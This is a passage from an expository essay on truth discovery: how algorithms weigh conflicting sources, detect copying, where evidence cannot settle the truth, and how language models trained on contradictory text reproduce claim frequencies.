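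To begin with, the probability of each answer is its share of the vote. A's answers have 75% of the vote on each of the first four castles and 33% on the fifth, so A's score is (4 × 0.75 + 0.333)/5, or 0.667. B and C are each in the minority on two castles and in the majority on three, so each scores (2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75 + 0.667)/5, or 0.533. D scores 0.75. The weights follow from the formula:

| | Score, round 1 | Weight, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Weight, round 2 |
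|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide A | 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.807 | 1.43 |
| Guide B | 0.533 | 0.13 | 0.479 | −0.08 |
| Guide C | 0.533 | 0.13 | 0.479 | −0.08 |
| Guide D | 0.750 | 1.10 | 0.857 | 1.79 |

On the fifth castle, A's yes has a weight of 0.69 in the first round, and the two noes have a combined weight of 0.27. The difference of about 0.43 corresponds to odds of 1.53 to 1, or a 60% probability that the castle is open. The program has overturned a two-to-one majority because A has a better record on the other castles. It now gives A's answers on those castles a probability of 86%.

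The second round scores the guides against these new probabilities. A's score is (4 × 0.857 + 0.605)/5, or 0.807, while B's and C's scores fall slightly below one half. With the new weights, the probability of A's answer rises to 96% on the first four castles and 83% on the fifth. Further rounds would push A and D toward perfect scores, even though they gave only nine answers between them. That is far too little evidence for such confidence, so real applications need many more items per source.

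### Different kinds of error

This procedure is much older than the web. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for patients' records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true response. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates instead of a single score. The entry *e*ₛ(*k* | *c*) is the probability that observer *s* answers *k* when the truth is *c*.

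The table matters because people err in particular directions. If a cautious doctor calls 95% of sick patients sick, but also 30% of healthy ones, her verdict of "sick" raises the odds of sickness by a factor of 0.95/0.30, or about 3. Her verdict of "healthy" lowers those odds by a factor of 0.70/0.05, or 14. If we used a single accuracy score for her, we would treat the two verdicts as equally informative.

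The expectation-maximization algorithm estimates the truths and the error tables by alternating between two steps. In the expectation step, it computes for each patient *i* the probability *q*ᵢ(*c*) that the true answer is *c*. This is proportional to

*π*(*c*) × the product, over all observers *s*, of *e*ₛ(the answer *s* gave | *c*),

where *π*(*c*) is how common *c* is among all patients. The algorithm then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 for each patient. In the maximization step, it treats these probabilities as fractional patients and counts them:

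*e*ₛ(*k* | *c*) = (sum of *q*ᵢ(*c*) over the patients for whom *s* answered *k*) / (sum of *q*ᵢ(*c*) over all patients *s* assessed),

and *π*(*c*) becomes the average of *q*ᵢ(*c*). The castle example was a stripped-down form of this, with one error rate per guide and yes and no assumed equally common.

Each pair of steps makes the recorded answers at least as probable under the model as they were before. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", finds a good fit to the recorded answers, but that fit may not match the truth. With an unlucky starting point, it can even give the opposite of the true answer to every question. The model also assumes that, given the true answer, observers make errors independently of one another.

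Questions with several right answers call for a similar distinction between errors. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) uses the cast of a Harry Potter film as an example. IMDB lists three actors correctly, Netflix lists only one of them, and a bad website lists two of them along with Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. If an actor needs the support of half the sources, Johnny Depp is excluded, but so is Rupert Grint, whom only IMDB lists. If a third is enough, both are included. A single accuracy score does not help, because Netflix and the bad website are each right about two of the four names. The paper's model therefore estimates separately how often a source leaves out truths and how often it adds falsehoods. This distinction is useful for text in general, because a short encyclopedia entry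 omits a great deal and invents little, while gossip may do the opposite.

The best-known early algorithm for the web was TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2008. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) describes its steps. Every website starts with the same trust score, for example 0.8. A value is wrong only if every site that gives it is wrong, so a value on two such sites has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, probability of being wrong. Similar values support each other, so a site that lists two of a book's three authors adds some confidence to the full list. Each site's new trust score is the average confidence in its values, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle.

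Multiplying the error probabilities assumes that the sites are independent, and it quickly produces near certainty. TruthFinder's remedy is a damping factor that shrinks all the results. A factor of 0.3, for example, lowers the confidence in the value on two sites from 96% to 72%. But the same factor applies whether the two sites are independent or copies of each other. Dong and colleagues also point out that when TruthFinder calculates its confidence in a value, it leaves out the sites that give a different one.

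### Catching copiers by their mistakes

Copying distorts the scores as well as the votes. If D had copied its four answers from A, their agreement would be no evidence that A is reliable. Removing D from the castle example lowers the probability of A's answer on the fifth castle after the first round from 60% to 53%.

Dong and colleagues proposed a method that finds copiers by looking for shared errors. An item has one true value and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely on the same error. Similarly, a teacher who sees the same odd mistake on two exams can infer that the students probably shared their work, whereas matching correct answers may only mean that both studied.

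A shared false value is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true value. Suppose that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each item has 100 possible false values, and that a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. Two independent sources both give the true value with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If one copies from the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.768. Each shared true value therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 0.768/0.64, or 1.2. Two independent sources give the same false value with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.0004, compared with about 0.16 if one copies, so each shared false value multiplies the odds by about 400. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

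Applying this requires knowing which values are false, so the program alternates between estimating which sources copy and estimating which values are true. Where it finds probable copying, it discounts the votes instead of deleting them, because copiers also check facts and add their own. If three sources give the same value, and each pair has a 40% probability of a copying relationship, the first counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46. The value gets about 2.1 votes instead of 3.

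In one worked example, five databases list the employers of five computer scientists. The first database is right about all five people, the second about three and the third about only two. The fourth and fifth are copies of the third with small changes. A simple vote gets three employers wrong because the three related databases outvote the other two. A program that checks for copying at first calculates an 87% probability of copying between the first two databases, because they share three values. In the next round it estimates that all three values are true, and the probability falls to 18%. The probabilities of copying among the other three databases stay at 97% or higher. Accounting for copying corrects two of the three errors, and adding accuracy scores corrects the last one.

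The researchers then tested the method on 877 online bookstores and their 24,364 listings of who wrote 1,263 computer science books. For 100 randomly chosen books, they compared the results with the authors printed on the cover:

| Method | Share of author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Accuracy and copy detection | 87% |
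| Both, with support from similar lists | 89% |

Bookstores that others copied were not necessarily reliable. A vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores was right 58% of the time, less often than a vote among all the bookstores.

The method is vulnerable to errors that people make independently for the same reason. Two travel writers can both mistake Philadelphia for the capital of Pennsylvania without copying. One version of the program allows for popular errors by treating a common false value as weaker evidence of copying, but it does so because a common value might be true.

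Dong and colleagues also simulated groups of falsifiers that all gave the same false value among 25 ordinary sources. When the group consisted of one source and its exact copies, even 1,000 of them could not get a single falsehood accepted. Six were enough when the copies took only half of their other answers from the original and filled in the rest at random. Four were enough when the original was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of it, though getting five falsehoods accepted this way took more than 700. A liar can still build up a high trust score by being accurate on undisputed matters, then use it to get an important falsehood accepted.

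### Tests on stocks and flights

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015; first appeared in 2012) gave these methods a harder test, using data the researchers had expected to be clean. In 2011 they collected figures for 1,000 stocks from 55 websites on every weekday in July, and times and gates for 1,200 flights from 38 websites on every day in December. The answer key for flights came from the airlines' own sites and covered 100 flights. For stocks, it was the majority value among five popular financial sites and covered 200 stocks, so the stock test measures agreement with those five sites and only indirectly with the facts.

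On the day the researchers analyzed in detail, the websites gave more than one value for 83% of the stock figures. About half of those conflicts came from ambiguity, for example because one site reported a yearly dividend and another a quarterly one. When more than half the sites agreed on a stock figure, it matched the answer key 98% of the time. For flights the rate was only 88%, because several groups of flight sites shared the same bad data.

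| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Simple vote after removing known copiers | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy and copy detection | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| Best method without outside help | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Best method when given the sources' real accuracy | 95.8% | 96.0% |

On flight data, 11 of the 15 more sophisticated methods did worse than a simple vote. Copies of bad sites dominated the first guess at the truth, so those sites got high scores and more influence in the next round, while sites with the right times looked unreliable. Copy detection fixed this problem for flights. On stock data it made the results worse, because it treated slightly different roundings of a correct figure as errors and mistook sites that shared those roundings for copiers.

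When the researchers supplied the sources' real accuracy, measured against the answer key, every method beat the simple vote on flights. This is good evidence that weighting sources is the right approach and that the hard part is finding the weights. But better knowledge of accuracy or copying would have fixed only 12 of 20 mistakes that the best method made on flights. In seven of the other eight, more than half the sites gave the wrong value.

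Adding sources did not always help. When the researchers added sites one at a time, starting with the most useful, the results for most methods peaked after five stock sites or nine flight sites and then got worse. The best single stock site did as well as the best method of combining all 55. This is evidence against expecting truth to emerge from the quantity of text alone, although a program that could recognize the bad sites would do no worse for including them.

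Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 algorithms on five real collections and on artificial data, and none was consistently the most accurate. They also objected to the usual answer keys, which generally cover less than 10% of a collection, and built a generator of artificial data for which every true value is known. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) likewise found, in experiments on artificial data, that sparse keys bias comparisons between methods. A user with no answer key therefore has little basis for choosing between algorithms whose results may differ by ten or twenty percentage points.

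### Scoring the whole web

The largest application came from Google. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) proposed rating web pages by whether their facts were correct, rather than by incoming links, which Google's PageRank uses. Sixteen programs had extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages. The researchers used these facts to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

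The main technical problem was that the extraction programs made far more errors than the pages did. In one example, five programs read eight pages about Obama's nationality and produced 12 reports of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya". But two unreliable programs produced six of the Kenya reports and only two of the USA reports. The model scored both the programs and the pages, gave those two programs little weight, and inferred that four pages gave USA, two gave Kenya and two gave no nationality. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong countries, the four USA pages have a total weight of 10.8 against 5.4 for the two Kenya pages, which makes the probability of USA 99.5%.

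The scores were almost unrelated to popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The researchers also manually checked 100 random websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A majority vote would outvote accurate but obscure sites like these, so this result is encouraging for the middle claim.

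Most of the 15 failures were sites whose facts were too trivial to count. From one site about Hindi films, for example, the programs had mostly extracted the fact that the films were in Hindi. The facts were also simple, like birthplaces and nationalities, and a site can get every birthplace right and still be wrong about medicine. The researchers could not detect copying among billions of pages, and left this as an open problem. The most accurate versions also relied on an answer key, since they set their starting scores from Freebase, an existing database of facts, which improved the results considerably. Freebase also supplied many of the labels for the test, so the comparison probably overstates their accuracy.

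Language models have since made the extraction step much easier, because a single model can list the claims on a page, including claims that don't fit a three-part formula. But judging sources still requires a track record. If a chatbot searches the web for a date and finds a dozen pages that disagree, it has a dozen sources but only one item, so the castle procedure can only count votes. To weigh the pages, the chatbot needs to know how the same sites have done on other questions, either from stored scores like Google's or from what it learned about them in training. Experiments are needed to determine whether training teaches models such weights.

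In recent work, the sources to be weighted are often language models. Weighting did little to improve the results of Kohli's panel of nine models. It can give better judges more influence, but that could not help on the items that all nine got wrong.

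## What conflicting reports cannot settle, however many there are

More data would fix only some of the mistakes that truth discovery programs make. An answer is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would distinguish it from its rivals. If two rival answers would lead sources to write exactly the same things, a billion reports are no more help in choosing between them than a hundred. Such cases don't refute the middle claim, which covers only questions that the sources settle, but they reduce the number of questions it covers. They count against the strong claim, because someone could often find the answer by other means.

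*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) treats both problems for sources that answer yes-or-no questions independently. Its formulas show how much more data a program needs when scarcity is the only problem. If the sources are right 60% of the time instead of 70%, which halves their advantage over guessing, the program needs roughly 16 times as many questions to measure their reliability equally well. If each source answers only a tenth of the questions instead of all of them, the program needs about 100 times as many, because any two sources will have only one question in a hundred in common. A large corpus can often supply that much data.

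Comparing the answers of only two sources can't show how accurate each one is, however many questions they answer. Suppose two guidebooks list which castles are open in winter, and they agree on 74% of a very large number of castles. One may be right 90% of the time and the other 80%. But they would agree just as often if one were always right and the other right 74% of the time, or if each were right about 85% of the time.

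A third guidebook resolves this. Let *a*₁ be twice the share of castles on which guide 1 is right, minus 1, and let *c*₁₂ be twice the share on which guides 1 and 2 agree, minus 1. If errors are independent, *c*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂, and the same holds for the other pairs, so

*a*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃.

If guide 3 agrees with guide 1 on 66% of the castles and with guide 2 on 62%, the result is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, or 0.64. Then *a*₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, so guide 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

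The calculation can sometimes reveal that the errors are not independent. If guide 1 agreed with each of the other two on 80% of the castles, and those two agreed with each other on 65%, *a*₁² would be 1.2, and guide 1 would have to be right more than 100% of the time. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) uses algebraic failures to reject groups of classifiers whose errors are too correlated. But guides whose errors are dependent can also produce a possible result. Three exact copies of one bad guidebook always agree, so the formula implies that all three are always right or always wrong.

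### The mirror image

Choosing between 90% and 10% means choosing between two possible worlds. In the first, each guide has its own probability *p* of being right about any castle. In the second, every castle that was open in the first is closed, and vice versa, and each guide is right with probability 1 − *p*.

If a castle is open in the first world, a guide lists it as open with probability *p*. In the second world the castle is closed, and the guide correctly lists it as closed with probability 1 − *p*, so it still lists it as open with probability *p*. The same holds for castles that are closed in the first world. Since the guides err independently, the probability of the whole table of answers is the product of the probabilities of its entries, which are the same in both worlds. The two worlds are therefore equally likely to produce any given table, even though every castle's status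 is reversed. This is why Dawid and Skene's algorithm can return the opposite of every true answer.

To rule out the mirror-image world, where the true answers and the sources' reliabilities are all reversed, Bonald and Combes assume that the sources are better than chance on average. They prove that every source's reliability is then identifiable, provided at least three sources are not merely guessing. Condorcet's theorem rests on a similar assumption. But the reports can't justify the assumption, because they would be the same in either world.

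The most direct justification is to check some of the answers. Suppose we know a guide is right either 80% or 20% of the time, and we visit ten castles and find it was right about nine. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by four, and each error divides them by four, which leaves odds of about 65,000 to 1. One such guide is enough to judge the others, which must be better than chance if they agree with it more than half the time. Google's researchers did something similar when they took their starting scores from an existing database of facts.

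Practical experience is another possible justification. People who were usually wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous would soon discover their mistake. Language also rules out some kinds of widespread error. If everyone had always used "open" for castles with locked gates, the word would mean "closed". Neither argument goes far beyond everyday matters. Physicians treated fevers with bloodletting for centuries, and experience did little to correct them because many patients recover from a fever whatever the treatment.

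The tie also has to be broken separately for each kind of question on which reliability may differ. People may be right about most other state capitals, but that does not show whether Philadelphia is one. On questions with many possible answers, errors in the same direction cause a similar problem. If every thermometer in a country reads two degrees too high, the readings agree as well as they would if all were correct.

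### Finding out who knows what

One trusted observation can help answer a question it doesn't address. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, give the example of a reliable blood test that shows patient 1 has a condition. Dr. A says that patient 2 has it too, and Dr. B disagrees. So far there is no reason to prefer either doctor. Then it emerges that Dr. A had earlier said patient 1 did not have the condition. The test shows that Dr. A was wrong about patient 1 and so is not an expert on this condition, which makes it reasonable to believe Dr. B about patient 2. This is not proof, since Dr. B may not be an expert either.

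A single mistake is enough to expose Dr. A because the framework assumes that sources are honest and that experts are always right within their expertise. A false report must therefore come from a source that has gone beyond its expertise. In *A Logic of Expertise* (2021), Singleton describes an economist who reports that vaccination will help the economy recover but will also cause health problems. If only the first part is true, the report as a whole is false, but it is true as far as the economist's expertise goes, so a reader who ignores the medical part can still learn from it.

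*Truth-tracking with Non-expert Information Sources* (Singleton and Booth, 2024) drops the trusted test and asks what a learner can find out from ordinary sources alone. Each source can tell some states of the world apart but not others. A source is an expert on a statement if it can distinguish every state where the statement is true from every state where it is false. Each source eventually reports everything it can't rule out, and nothing else, so a source that can't tell whether a patient is ill will report both that he is and that he isn't. A learner solves a question if, in any possible world and whatever the order of the reports, it eventually reaches the right answer and keeps it. The learner need not know when it has reached that answer.

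In their example, a doctor can tell whether a patient has at least one of two conditions, X and Y, but not which. A technician can test for X only. They examine two patients:

| Patient's actual condition | Doctor can't rule out | Technician can't rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y only | X only, Y only, both | Y only, neither | Y only |
| Both | X only, Y only, both | X only, both | X only, both |

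The doctor knows that the first patient has at least one condition, and the technician knows that it isn't X, so it must be Y, although neither the doctor nor the technician can diagnose Y. For the second patient, the learner finds out that X is present but can never find out whether Y is. It does learn that the technician evidently can't detect Y, because the technician can't rule out either "X only" or "both".

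Singleton and Booth prove that a question is solvable exactly when its answer is the same in any two worlds that would produce the same reports. This is identifiability again, and it is very demanding. In some possible worlds, the sources know nothing and each reports every possibility whatever the facts are, so no question about whether a patient has a condition is solvable in all worlds.

In a particular world, the reports settle whether a statement is true exactly when it or its negation follows logically from a set of true statements, each of which has at least one source that is an expert on it. Because different statements may have different experts, the reports can reveal all the facts of a case even if no source is an expert on everything. When the reports don't settle every fact, the learner can still narrow the possibilities to the states that no source rules out.

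Discovering how much a source knows is a separate problem, and it is easier for sources that know less. A learner can identify a source that knows nothing from the first patient, because it reports every possibility. To confirm that a source can distinguish all possible states, a learner must see its reports on all but one of them. This takes three patients with different combinations if there are two conditions, and 1,023 if there are ten. In general, a learner can determine how much a source knows only if the actual states in the available cases, together with the states the source can't distinguish from them, include all possible states except at most one. A corpus may therefore be enough to settle the facts but not to show the full extent of each author's expertise.

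Another of their theorems is about how much a learner must trust its sources. It covers learners that ignore differences in wording, don't change their minds if the whole record is repeated, and accept that sources report only what they can't rule out. Such a learner finds everything that can be found only if it trusts its sources as much as the reports so far allow. If a source has said that a patient is ill and has not said the opposite, the learner must assume for the time being that the source can tell whether the patient is ill. If the source later says the opposite, the learner can withdraw its trust. As with the mirror image, the learner needs some trust before it has evidence. If it believed only what it could strictly deduce, it would never get started, because the source might still turn out to know nothing.

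Singleton and Booth assume that sources report everything they can't rule out, which they acknowledge is a very strong assumption. A doctor who thinks X more likely than Y will usually write only "X", so most texts show the limits of their writers' knowledge much less clearly than this assumption implies. On the other hand, the framework gives no weight to a non-expert's educated guess, while a statistical method could combine many such guesses into good evidence. They also assume a finite number of possible worlds, which avoids the old problem of generalizing from a finite number of cases.

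### Agreeing on the data but not on what they mean

If readers can't work out whom to trust from the reports alone, they have to start with assumptions, and these may differ. A common reply is that enough shared evidence will make the differences disappear. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to this effect for two learners who observe the same endless sequence of events and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. The learners must "agree on what events are possible", as *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) puts it. They may disagree about how probable an event is, but neither may give zero probability to something the other considers possible. Each learner can then be certain that the two sets of predictions about the entire future will become arbitrarily close.

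QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates this with a skeptic and an optimist who watch someone flip a biased coin. At first the skeptic thinks the next flip has an 11% chance of coming up heads, and the optimist thinks it has an 89% chance. After *n* flips with *k* heads, the skeptic's figure is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 9) and the optimist's is (*k* + 8)/(*n* + 9), so they differ by only 7/(*n* + 9). In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, they were at about 63.5% and 64.7% after 600 flips. (Strictly speaking, a different theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias, because Blackwell and Dubins's guarantee is in terms of the learners' own probabilities.)

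Without this condition, the learners may never agree. If one is certain that the coin lands heads exactly 30% of the time and the other is certain that it's 60%, each will attribute any result to luck, and they will never move closer. Part of the theorem still holds if only one learner is open-minded. If the optimist considers everything possible that the skeptic does, the skeptic can be certain that they will come to agree, but the optimist may not be. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that in many cases where the original condition fails, learners can still agree in a weaker sense, about the near future and at almost all times.

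But the theorem is about predicting further observations. Two people who read the same documents may end up making the same predictions about the next document and still disagree about whether the documents are true. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows how this can happen to perfectly rational readers who are slightly unsure how to interpret what they see.

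Here is their main example with some numbers filled in. Two people read reviews to find out whether a drug works, and both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. Reader 1 is 99% sure that about 70% of reviews will be positive if the drug works, and that about 70% will be negative if it doesn't. Reader 2 believes the same, but with 72% instead of 70%. "About" means within half a percentage point. Each leaves a 1% chance that the reviews are uninformative, in which case any share of positive reviews is equally likely.

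Suppose 70% of a huge number of reviews are positive. Reader 1 expected exactly this if the drug works, so he becomes 99.99% sure that it does. Reader 2 expected either 72% or 28%, and the sample is too large for the difference to be due to chance. She concludes that the reviews are uninformative and goes back to thinking the drug is 50% likely to work. Both now expect 70% of future reviews to be positive, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but they disagree about the drug, and further reviews will not resolve the disagreement.

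Before reading, each reader was almost certain that he would learn the truth and almost as certain that the other would not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as a reader's uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence shrinks toward zero, the probability he gives to learning the truth approaches 1. But however certain two readers are about how to interpret the evidence, adding an arbitrarily small doubt of a particular form can make both nearly sure they will go on disagreeing.

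The result holds only for some kinds of doubt. If very large deviations from what the readers expect seem much less likely than moderately large ones, as with a bell curve, a small amount of doubt does little to prevent agreement. Agreement can fail if large deviations remain fairly plausible, as they often do when people are unsure of their own model. The disagreement may also take many reviews to appear. After a few hundred, nobody could distinguish 70% from 72%, and both readers would be almost certain that the drug works. They would disagree only after seeing a far larger sample, so in this case more evidence reduces agreement.

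Acemoglu and colleagues argue that it can be rational to lose confidence in a conclusion because there is too much evidence for it. In their example, inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty or were reacting to something else. Similarly, if a million pages make the same claim, one reader may see overwhelming evidence while another suspects an organized campaign. Only evidence about how people came to write those pages could settle their dispute.

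### Missing and selected evidence

Much of what people once knew is not in any corpus because nobody wrote it down or because the writing is lost. Whether a document survives often depends on what it says and who wrote it, so the surviving documents may not be the fair sample that random loss would leave. No history by a Carthaginian survives, so historians know Carthage's wars with Rome mainly from Greek and Roman writers. Where those writers agree about Carthage's motives, they may be right, or they may share a point of view that a Carthaginian would have disputed.

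A lost text can leave traces in other texts. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the earth goes around the sun. His own account is lost, but we know about the theory because Archimedes described it. Where there is no trace, the corpus may be the same whether or not an event happened. The lighthouse is a mild case, because the ships' logs would be the same whether the keeper first lit the lamp in 1841 or 1842.

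Selective publication is harder to notice because the record can look complete. Suppose ten published trials all favor a drug. The drug may work, and researchers may have run only those ten trials. Or the drug may do nothing, and researchers may have run 400 trials, of which journals published only the ten that favored it by chance. By the usual standard, about one in 40 trials of an ineffective drug will favor it. A program that weighted the ten papers by their authors' reliability might not detect the problem, since each paper may report its own trial honestly and accurately.

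These two worlds do not look exactly alike, because lucky results tend to fall just above the threshold for statistical significance. Statisticians can test for this pattern, though with only ten trials they will often miss it. Public registers are a better remedy if researchers enter every trial before they know its result. A reader who finds 400 registered trials and ten published results knows that 390 results are missing, even without knowing what they were.

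The same problem affects ordinary writing. Newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, so someone who only counted news stories would think flying is extremely dangerous. Reading more newspapers would not correct this impression, because they all leave out the safe landings. Airline statistics would correct it, because they count safe flights too. A system can therefore overcome selection in its corpus if the corpus also contains records that follow a different rule about what to include, and if the system gives those records priority over the much larger number of stories.

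### Theories that fit the same evidence

Even a complete and accurate record of everything anyone has observed might not determine which theory is true. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. One reason for it, given by the French physicist Pierre Duhem in the early 1900s, is that scientists can only test a theory together with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, logic alone does not show whether to give up the theory or one of the assumptions. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity seemed to require. Either the theory was wrong or an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist.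 Newton's theory was wrong, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

In some cases, no observation could decide between rival theories. Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting through space at a constant speed. One can also invent such rivals by adding to any theory an undetectable particle that does nothing. Some argue that if every theory has rivals like these, evidence never gives us a reason to believe one of them over the others.

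The strongest reply is that the evidence may support one theory more than another even when both fit it equally well. Suppose one theory predicts an observation exactly, while its rival has an adjustable parameter with 100 equally likely values, only one of which gives the same prediction. The observation had a probability of 1 under the first theory and 0.01 under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 100. Scientists who prefer the theory with fewer adjustable parameters are therefore often following the evidence and not just their taste. A defender of the second theory could fix the parameter at the right value and call the result a new theory, which would predict the observation just as well. But that value had only a 1 in 100 chance before the observation, so the defender would need an independent reason to choose it.

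This still requires starting assumptions, because someone has to decide how probable the two theories were before the observation. But it does mean that a rival theory isn't equally credible just because it exists. In the case of the drifting universe, there may also be no fact about the drift to discover.

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories that make the same predictions today may not do so tomorrow, because predictions also depend on what else we know and what our instruments can detect, and both change. This is a good defense of science, but it is less help to a system that can only read, because its corpus may not contain the observation that separates the theories. Sometimes the corpus does contain the observation, but nobody has recognized it. Astronomers in Paris recorded Neptune on two nights in May 1795, but they mistook it for a star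 and attributed the small difference between its two positions to error.

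## What text prediction does with contradictory statements

A language model in training gets the lowest penalty by giving each of several conflicting claims a probability equal to how often it occurs in a given context. Unlike a truth discovery program, it doesn't have to identify which claim is true.

### Matching frequencies

Suppose many documents say in which year a ship sank. 40% of them give the true year and 60% all give the same false year. If the model gives the true year a probability of *p* and the false one 1 − *p*, its average penalty is

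−0.4 log *p* − 0.6 log(1 − *p*).

The average penalty is lowest when *p* is 0.4, where it equals 0.67 with natural logarithms. If the model gave the true year a probability of 0.99, the average penalty would be 2.77, about four times as high. So even if a model had worked out the right year, training would push the probability it gives that year back toward 40%. With any number of competing answers, the average penalty is lowest when each answer's probability matches its share.

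A model's predictions depend on context because some kinds of document give the true answer more often than others. If encyclopedias give the true year 90% of the time and souvenir shops give it 10% of the time, a model that can tell the two apart will learn a separate probability for each.

A user sees one answer and not the probabilities behind it. The software that picks the answer has a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs each answer as often as its probability says. Near zero, it almost always outputs the most probable answer. The table shows what this does to a true answer that 40% of documents give:

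| Temperature | Chance of the true answer if the other 60% scatter evenly over six wrong answers | Chance of the true answer if the other 60% share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At low temperature, the model in effect picks the most common answer in its training text. A correct answer can be the most common even if only a minority of sources give it, as long as the other sources make different errors. If most sources make the same error, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it more reliably.

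### An answer as a weighted vote

Owain Evans, an AI researcher, applied the idea of a vote to chatbots in a dialogue written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were among the best models. He credits the basic picture to Andrew Trask. Imagine that a model has memorized every document in its corpus. When someone asks a question, each document votes for the answer it contains, and its vote counts for more if the text leading up to that answer resembles the question. Post-training then adds weight to the kinds of text that led to truthful answers in the raters' judgment. (A simpler program has to measure the resemblance, or the picture would explain a language model by assuming one.)

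This picture is meant for answers that a model gives immediately, without first writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought). For example, when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, GPT-3.5 immediately answered "No". It almost certainly had not gone through the proof. It gave the answer found in mathematical texts, as most people who know the theorem would. Evans thinks it is misleading to call this parroting, since a weighted vote of many people is usually more accurate than an imitation of any one of them. But he expects the vote to fail where nearly all human answers are poor.

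This is close to truth discovery, which weights a source by its record on other questions. In Evans's account, a document instead gets more weight if it resembles the question or the texts that raters approved of, so the weights will track reliability only as far as the raters could judge it.

Evans says the picture is inaccurate, because models can do some reasoning without writing anything down. They can answer elementary math questions that don't appear in any document. They can also sometimes work out whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell, which requires recalling two birth years and comparing them, though GPT-4 struggled with such comparisons when the years were close. Training might conceivably combine the evidence in advance, so that a model learns a conclusion along with the facts that support it. Evans thought this unlikely for complex scientific questions, since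 models trained on "A is B" did not even learn that B is A.

When a model writes out a chain of thought, its answer departs further from the vote, because the reasoning can determine the answer, although it doesn't always. Leading models now usually reason at length before answering hard questions, so the voting picture fits them best on quick questions of fact. That picture was always partly speculative, and Evans presented no new experiments.

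### Beating every teacher

A model that only imitates people may outperform all of them, just as a vote can be more accurate than any of the voters. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) shows when this happens in a setting where a randomly chosen expert answers each question and the model sees unlimited examples. The model learns the average of the experts' probabilities for each answer. At a temperature of 1, its score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. As the temperature falls toward zero, the model increasingly chooses the answer with the highest average probability. At low temperatures, it beats the best expert if and only if always choosing that answer would.

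They prove that this works for a single expert who sometimes answers at random and is otherwise right. If there are ten options and he answers at random 90% of the time, he gives the right answer 19% of the time and each wrong one only 9% of the time. A low-temperature model trained on his answers would always be right.

A low-temperature model trained on specialists' answers can also outperform each specialist. Suppose ten experts each know one of ten subjects and guess among five options in the other nine. On any question, one expert knows the answer and nine guess, so the right answer has an average probability of (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10, or 28%, and each wrong one has 18%. If the subjects come up equally often, each expert is right 28% of the time, while the low-temperature model is always right. But the proof assumes that the nine guess at random. If they all wrongly believed that Philadelphia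 was the capital of Pennsylvania, the model would give that answer too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three separate models, one on games by players rated below 1000, one on those below 1300 and one on those below 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters (weights) and learned to predict the text of the game record without being given the rules, a view of the board or any sign of which moves were good. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

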